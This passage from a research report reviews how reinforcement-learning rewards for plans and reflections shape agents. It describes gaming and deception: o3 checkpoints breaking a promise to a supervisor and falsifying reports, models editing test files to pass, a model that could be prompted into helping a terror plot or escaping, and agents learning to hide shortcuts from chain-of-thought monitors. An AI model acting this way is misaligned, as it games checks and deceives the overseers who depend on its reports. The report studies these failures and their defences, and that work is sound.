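Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown too if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. The grader gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others, including a set of more realistic agentic coding exercises.

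Another test measured the agent's honesty by requiring it to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

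The late checkpoint mostly did whatever it believed the grader would reward. The 87% is close to how often it broke the promise before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the agent could falsify a regulatory report.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this explicitly.

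They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. These models had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. The table gives the grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Opponent of the grader | Original model | Reward hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Users | 29 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Average of users, leadership and EU law | 33 | 86 |
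| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of users, leadership and EU law | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so both models seem to have learned something broader than that specific hack. The smaller effect in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that it had developed a weaker tendency to reward hack. The effect may also be smaller because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company.

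### Doubts about the study

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% isn't an estimate of how the o3 that the public used would behave. Safety training doesn't necessarily remove the tendency, since the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, a released model, favoured the grader by 33 points. Most of the tasks were short, so it is unclear whether an agent would keep following a grader's preferences over hours of research.

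Some of the beliefs were strange. A company's leadership is unlikely to care about quotation marks, so a model might reasonably give such a rule little weight. Favoring the grader on these choices is therefore weak evidence of a dangerous motive. The honesty results are more worrying because leadership plausibly wants honesty and breaking the promise is clearly wrong.

The documents could also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models' other behaviour before and after this training. They had to adjust the method repeatedly before it worked, so if a new model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether the model did not seek reward or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

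*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports some of this caution. It trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, so that the model might learn to cheat on coding tests without becoming worse in other ways. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour, so beliefs implanted this way may be too shallow to guide behaviour in some situations. In the o3 study, shallow beliefs would be more likely to hide reward-seeking than to create a false sign of it, because a belief that has no influence produces no gap.

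None of these graders scored plans or reflections. Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, but they did not compare it with training on process rewards. A grader that scores an agent's plan could encourage the agent to think about what kind of plan will score well. It could also penalise plans that openly aim for a high score, and the agent might then stop writing that aim down.

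### Reasoning about graders during training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (OpenAI, 2026), describes how o3 began to write about its graders. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the situation described to the model. For example, a model given an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

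Metagaming increased during o3's capabilities training in both safety tests and difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole increase, because metagaming also rose in an environment where reasoning length stayed about the same. The model sometimes referred to its graders with words such as "watchers" or "scoreboard", which a search for "grader" would miss.

A model can think about a grader and still do what the user wants, so such reasoning doesn't prove reward-seeking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed rare during this period. The effects of later safety training varied widely between tests. The figures below are percentages of attempts.

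| Test | Metagaming, before safety training | Metagaming, deployed o3 | Misaligned action, before | Misaligned action, deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |

The improvement on the log test could mean that the model had learned to be honest, or it could still have been reasoning about oversight without writing this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. They warn that penalising such reasoning in the chain of thought might only teach a model to hide it.

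There is evidence that models can be aware of grading without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that suppressing this kind of awareness mostly changed style and presentation, and did not cause severe misbehaviour.

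### Anthropic's model trained on flawed tasks

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when training tasks encourage cheating. They trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, readily cheated on tests and benchmarks.

The model behaved no worse than the ordinary Claude Opus on requests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the open internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it in an added prompt that it would be graded and placing a clearly visible grader in the environment.

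In a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, by contrast, training on overt reward hacking made a model misbehave on unrelated prompts too. The newer result is more reassuring about everyday conversations but less so about agents, because much of their work looks like a graded task, with tests to pass and a result to submit.

Qi and colleagues' result raises a possible problem for agents that learn to write a plan or a review in a fixed format while a grader scores it, although the study did not cover rewards for planning or reflection. The agent could come to associate the format with grading and might behave differently when using it. This is speculation, but developers could test it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the format.

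### Stopping in time

The best-supported remedy for over-optimisation is to test the agent regularly with a measure that doesn't affect its training, and to keep the version that does best. This measure could be a database check or a set of questions with known answers. In the film-editing experiment, separate outcome scores exposed the problem. Where no program can check the result, a stronger grader can be used instead. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this, but only in periodic tests, because it costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

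The grader for these checks should be different from the one used in training, as the OpenAI graders were in some of RubricEM's tests.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no grader. The model writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt. The method then calculates how probable the same model finds those answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

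The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write what the rubric calls for without seeing it. When the gap stops closing, training has probably stopped helping. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training grader's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint every time, so it was no use for detecting when training had stopped helping. However, the gap measures whether the model has absorbed the rubric, and the rubric may be flawed.

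### Better graders and changing rubrics

In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger training grader considerably reduced undeserved credit but did not make the model better overall. Even with the stronger grader, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A rubric for plans could cause the same problem if it mostly checks that certain items are present, because the agent can satisfy it by adding items.

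*RubricArmor* (2026) therefore repairs flaws in the rubric before training begins. It also describes the older defence of combining several reward models so that the model in training can't rely on the errors of any single one.

Yang and colleagues keep the rubric and the grader but ignore a random selection of the criteria at each training step. They ignore the same criteria for all rollouts of a question, so the rollouts can be compared fairly. Random removal makes it harder for the agent to rely on one easy criterion every time. The effect is weaker when two criteria reward the same thing, because if each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Another version of the method therefore removes similar criteria together.

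The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Criteria ignored at each step | Medical, best | Medical, average of steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring some criteria reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria ignored. This makes sense because, averaged over many random selections of criteria, the reward favours the same behaviour as the full rubric. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked better than continuing to train with either version of dropout, so dropout is most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is.

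These remedies work less well against reward-seeking. An agent that recognises a held-out test as a test may behave well there for the same reason it does in training. A new grader doesn't remove the motive either, since the agent can try to work out what the new grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the grader gap at several points during training, because a sudden rise could warn developers that the grader is rewarding something they didn't intend. They have not yet tested whether this warning would come early enough to be useful.

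## Whether the rewarded plans and reflections guide what agents do

An agent can learn to write better plans without acting any differently. If it would have gone to the microwave anyway, rewarding it for mentioning the microwave in its plan improves only the plan. A higher success rate doesn't prove that the agent follows its plans, because training on plans can change its actions in other ways too. A more direct test is to edit the plan and see whether the agent's actions change with it.

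### Editing a plan

Suppose the agent in the apple task begins with a plan to search the dining tables, heat the apple in the microwave and take it to the side table. A researcher can restart the agent many times from just after it has written the plan, using different versions of the plan. The invented figures below give the share of attempts in which the agent goes to a dining table first.

| Plan in the prompt | Agent guided by its plan | Agent that ignores its plan |
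|---|---|---|
| Original, dining tables first | 90% | 60% |
| None | 60% | 60% |
| A plan for cooling a mug | 55% | 60% |
| Edited, countertops first | 15% | 60% |

The edit changes the first agent's behaviour by 75 points and the second agent's not at all, although a grader would give both agents the same score for the original plan. With 20 attempts per version, chance alone could easily produce a 15-point difference, so detecting a small effect takes hundreds of attempts.

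Removing the plan is the simplest test, but the results are hard to interpret. The agent may work out the same plan again in its next reasoning step, making the written plan redundant even though the agent does plan. An agent trained to expect a plan may also do worse simply because the prompt looks unfamiliar. Substituting an unrelated plan of the same length helps to rule out unfamiliarity as the cause, much as the random percentages did in Ma and colleagues' pilot for RePro.

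Editing one step is more informative, as long as the new step is about as sensible as the old one. If the new step were to put the apple in the fridge, a competent agent would ignore it because the task calls for a hot apple. The plan also has to stay in the prompt. Liang and colleagues' set-up removes earlier reasoning after each step, so an edit could directly affect only the first command.

In MaR, Chen and colleagues score the agreement between an agent's plan and its actions. This agreement doesn't show that the plan guided the actions, because the agent may have written down what it was going to do anyway.

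None of this shows whether training made the plans more useful. To find out, researchers could swap plans between the agent before training and the agent after it. These success rates are also invented:

| Agent that acts | With the untrained agent's plans | With the trained agent's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30% | 32% |
| Trained | 50% | 52% |

Training raised success from 30% to 52%, but better plans account for only 2 of those 22 percentage points. If the grader's scores for plans rose sharply during training, most of the increase in scores would have been irrelevant to the task.

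One way to test a reflection is to check whether the next attempt repeats the same kind of failure. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) includes this test in a study of how language models revise their work on an open-ended task. In the apple task, delivering a second cold apple would be a repeat, while leaving a hot apple on the wrong table would be a new failure. The repeat rate should be compared with the rate expected by chance, because if 60% of all failures involve a cold apple, many repeats will be coincidental.

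In the LaMer experiments, agents did better when they could read only their reflections than when they could read only the record of earlier attempts, which suggests that the reflections influenced what they did. But the experiments don't show that higher-scoring reflections were more useful.

### Answers that don't depend on the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the influence of written reasoning on single answers. They cut the reasoning off after each token, forced the model to answer, and recorded how probable its eventual answer was at that point. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is:

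CIR = average over all cut-off points of JS(probability at the cut-off, probability with the full reasoning)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the full reasoning. Before the decisive step the probability is 0.1, and after it 0.9. Measured in bits, the divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.53, so CIR depends on where the decisive step comes:

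| Point at which the answer becomes probable | CIR |
|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0 |
| After a tenth of the reasoning | 0.05 |
| Halfway through | 0.27 |
| After nine tenths | 0.48 |

A CIR of 0 means that the reasoning did not change the answer's probability. But when the text is a plan, a low value can also mean that a short, decisive plan came first and a lot of padding followed.

Their second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning. A program deletes the model's answer wherever it appears in the text. GPT-4o-mini then predicts the answer twice, once from the question and the reasoning and once from the reasoning alone. SR is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because reasoning that skips steps can still pass.

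Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, rewarding only correct answers. Their main results come from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 40 types of puzzle from ReasoningGym, a collection of tasks that a program can check. During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 puzzle types and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 types. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

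One task was to apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers. Accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a general outline of the operations, without the intermediate grids. Such an outline resembles a plan, and a grader might well approve of it, but the model wasn't using it to work out the answer.

To check this interpretation, they trained separate models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were on average about 5 points more accurate than the models that wrote out their reasoning. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned were about 18 points more accurate. This makes the padding explanation unlikely for most of the low scores, because if a decisive step had been hidden near the start of the reasoning, training models to answer without it should have lowered accuracy.

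### Whether rewarding influence helps

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the model to imitate examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks where both measures were close to zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write out its reasoning as if teaching a student. The examples left out the final answers. The table gives approximate values at the end of reinforcement learning.

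| Examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. Even a few examples kept the reasoning from becoming empty, which suggests that the model could reason usefully about these tasks but had no incentive to start.

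The second remedy was a process reward, which added either the CIR or the SR of each rollout to the reward for a right answer, with equal weight. Each version raised the measure it targeted and generally the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same as when only right answers were rewarded. On tasks the model could hardly do, neither version reliably improved accuracy.

The process rewards therefore made the reasoning have more effect on what the model did, but didn't make the model better at the tasks. This still helps anyone who wants to check the model's work, though many advocates of process rewards hope for more. The examples did raise accuracy, perhaps because they also taught the model how to approach each task.

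Both rewards have loopholes. A model can raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, because GPT-4o-mini then doesn't need to see the question separately. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and SR still improved. CIR could reward a model for delaying the decisive step. In the table of cut-off points above, moving that step from the middle of the text to near the end raises CIR from 0.27 to 0.48, although the reasoning is no better.

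It is unclear how far these results extend to agents. An agent can't choose all its actions in advance, because it doesn't yet know things such as where an object it needs is. But it can choose each command before writing the reasoning that appears to lead to it. Researchers could measure this by cutting off the reasoning at one step and recording the probability of the next command. CogRouter already rewards reasoning that makes the command more probable, though a high probability alone doesn't show that the reasoning was needed.

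### Reflections that confirm the first answer

Reflection often has even less effect than the reasoning before it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (*First Try Matters*, 2025) studied how often reasoning models change their answers. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models, which ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They used a language model to mark every place where a solution reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first such place as reflection. Human checkers agreed with 94% of the marks in a sample.

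More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure understates the value of reflection. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right on its first answer, checks every answer once and corrects 2 of the 20 mistakes. Then 98% of its checks leave the answer unchanged, but it still fixes a tenth of its errors. The more relevant measure is how often a right answer follows a wrong one. In two smaller models that Kang and colleagues trained on long solutions, this happened about 4% to 6% of the time, so correction was rare by this measure too.

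They also, in effect, removed the reflections by using a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Some of that loss may come from the detector stopping too early, but the reflections probably improved accuracy somewhat. Allowing more reflection on problems that seemed likely to need it reduced the loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

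Training improved the first answer much more than the reflection. Reinforcement learning raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one. The additional gain from reflection was 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. Bensal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rewarded reflections directly: most of the improvement came on the first try.

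Reflections were still useful as training material. Kang and colleagues cut solutions off at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth, and trained models on equal amounts of text from each set. Models trained on the longest solutions were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, and nearly all of the difference came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections expose a model to several approaches to the same problem. If that is right, rewarding reflections could improve an agent even when they don't guide its actions, and an editing test would not detect the benefit.

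These were mathematics problems, where a model that rereads its own work gets no new information. When an agent in a simulator fails to heat an apple, the simulator's response gives it new information to reflect on.

### Two readings of empty reflection

One response to these findings is that developers should reward the quality of reflection. Rewarding right answers doesn't encourage useful reasoning if a model can do the task without it. Results from Yu and colleagues support this. When they rewarded the influence of reasoning, reasoning that had become empty under an outcome reward became more influential.

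The opposing view is that a reward for reflection will mostly produce text that looks reflective. A further experiment by Kang and colleagues gives this some support. They varied the share of training solutions in which the model corrected a mistake, from none to all, using the same problems. The trained models became no better at correcting their own mistakes. Copying the form of a correction didn't teach them to correct themselves, and rewarding that form may not either.

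The two results are compatible because the training signals were different. CIR measures whether the answer depends on the text, while imitation and most graders' scores depend only on what the text contains. The distinction isn't perfect, because SR also depends only on the text, and rewarding it raised CIR as well. On tasks where a model has to work through intermediate steps, writing those steps out clearly may be enough to make it use them. This is less likely with a reflection such as "I should search more carefully", which contains no steps to use.

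A plan or reflection can also influence an agent for the worse. In their survey, Liu, Gani and colleagues cite evidence that flawed reflection can reinforce a model's errors. For example, an agent might write that it should heat the apple for longer and then waste time doing so. Rewarding influence therefore works best when success is rewarded too, as in the experiments of Yu and colleagues.

Graders that read a plan can't tell whether the agent will use it. For a developer choosing a metacognitive reward, it therefore seems safer to assume that rising scores reflect better writing until a test that edits or swaps the plans shows otherwise.

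### Why some developers don't grade the chain of thought

So far, this report has used "plan" and "reasoning" almost interchangeably, but they can serve different purposes. An agent may write a plan for a user or a grader to read. Its chain of thought is text it writes as it works, which developers also read to find out what it is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat. Such a model is easier to monitor than one that intends to cheat but doesn't write it down.

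In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Grading this reasoning during training can make it less informative, because a model can learn to leave out whatever lowers its reward and still act on it.

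GRPO's arithmetic shows how this could happen. In the kitchen with an apple already on the side table, suppose a careless scorer gives all four rollouts a reward of 1 for that apple. In two rollouts, the agent writes in its chain of thought that it is using an apple it didn't heat. A grader that reads the chain of thought takes 0.5 off each of those two rewards for cheating.

| Rollouts | What the agent does | Mentions the shortcut | Reward | Advantage |
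|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Takes the shortcut | No | 1 | +1 |
| 3 and 4 | Takes the shortcut | Yes | 0.5 | −1 |

Training makes the agent less likely to mention the shortcut but doesn't discourage the shortcut itself, because all four rollouts took it. If the grader couldn't read the chain of thought, all four rewards would be 1 and the advantages 0. The agent would keep taking the shortcut, but a monitor could still detect it.

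A grader can penalise the shortcut without reading the agent's reasoning by checking its commands, since none of them heated an apple. This check works only for shortcuts that leave some trace in the agent's actions. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines also call for graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

OpenAI accidentally graded models' chains of thought during several reinforcement learning runs. It presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. That is reassuring about those runs, but a method that deliberately rewards reflection in the chain of thought would put pressure on that reasoning throughout training.

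Reasoning can become less informative even when it is hidden from graders. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how far they can control what they write when they do. Better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over it. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. The puzzles that Yu and colleagues' models solved just as well without reasoning are a small example of the first ability.

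### Grading a separate plan or report

Methods that reward reflection inside the chain of thought conflict with this policy. An agent can learn to write reflections that look good to the grader instead of recording its doubts or shortcuts. A grader that reads a whole rollout, as RubricEM's does, will also read any private reasoning in it unless the developer removes that text first. The SR reward is meant to make reasoning easier to check, but it has the same problem because it uses another model's reading of the reasoning as a reward. CIR doesn't require a reader, but it still changes what the model has an incentive to write.

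Developers could avoid the conflict by having the agent write its plan or reflection as a separate document and showing the grader only that document and the agent's actions. In the apple task, the agent could reason privately about where apples usually are, then write a three-step plan for the grader. MaR already has the agent write its plan as a distinct part of the response, and OpenAI's confessions are separate reports with their own reward.

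The developer can compare the plan with the agent's chain of thought. If the plan is to find and heat an apple but the chain of thought mentions using the one on the side table, the mismatch is a warning that the plan may not be guiding what the agent does. The comparison would be much less useful if the same grader had rewarded both texts, because training would have encouraged the agent to make them agree.

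The separation removes only the direct pressure. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so a high score for the plan also reinforces the private reasoning before it. The developer could apply the plan's reward only to the plan's tokens, as Bensal and colleagues did with reflections. But the same model writes both texts, so a habit of leaving awkward facts out of the plan could spread to the private reasoning.

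A separate plan is also easier for the agent to ignore. The agent has already done its thinking by the time it writes the plan, and may treat the plan as something to hand in rather than follow. To test this, researchers could edit the plan before the agent acts and see whether its actions change. They would also need to remove the agent's private reasoning, which may still contain the original plan.
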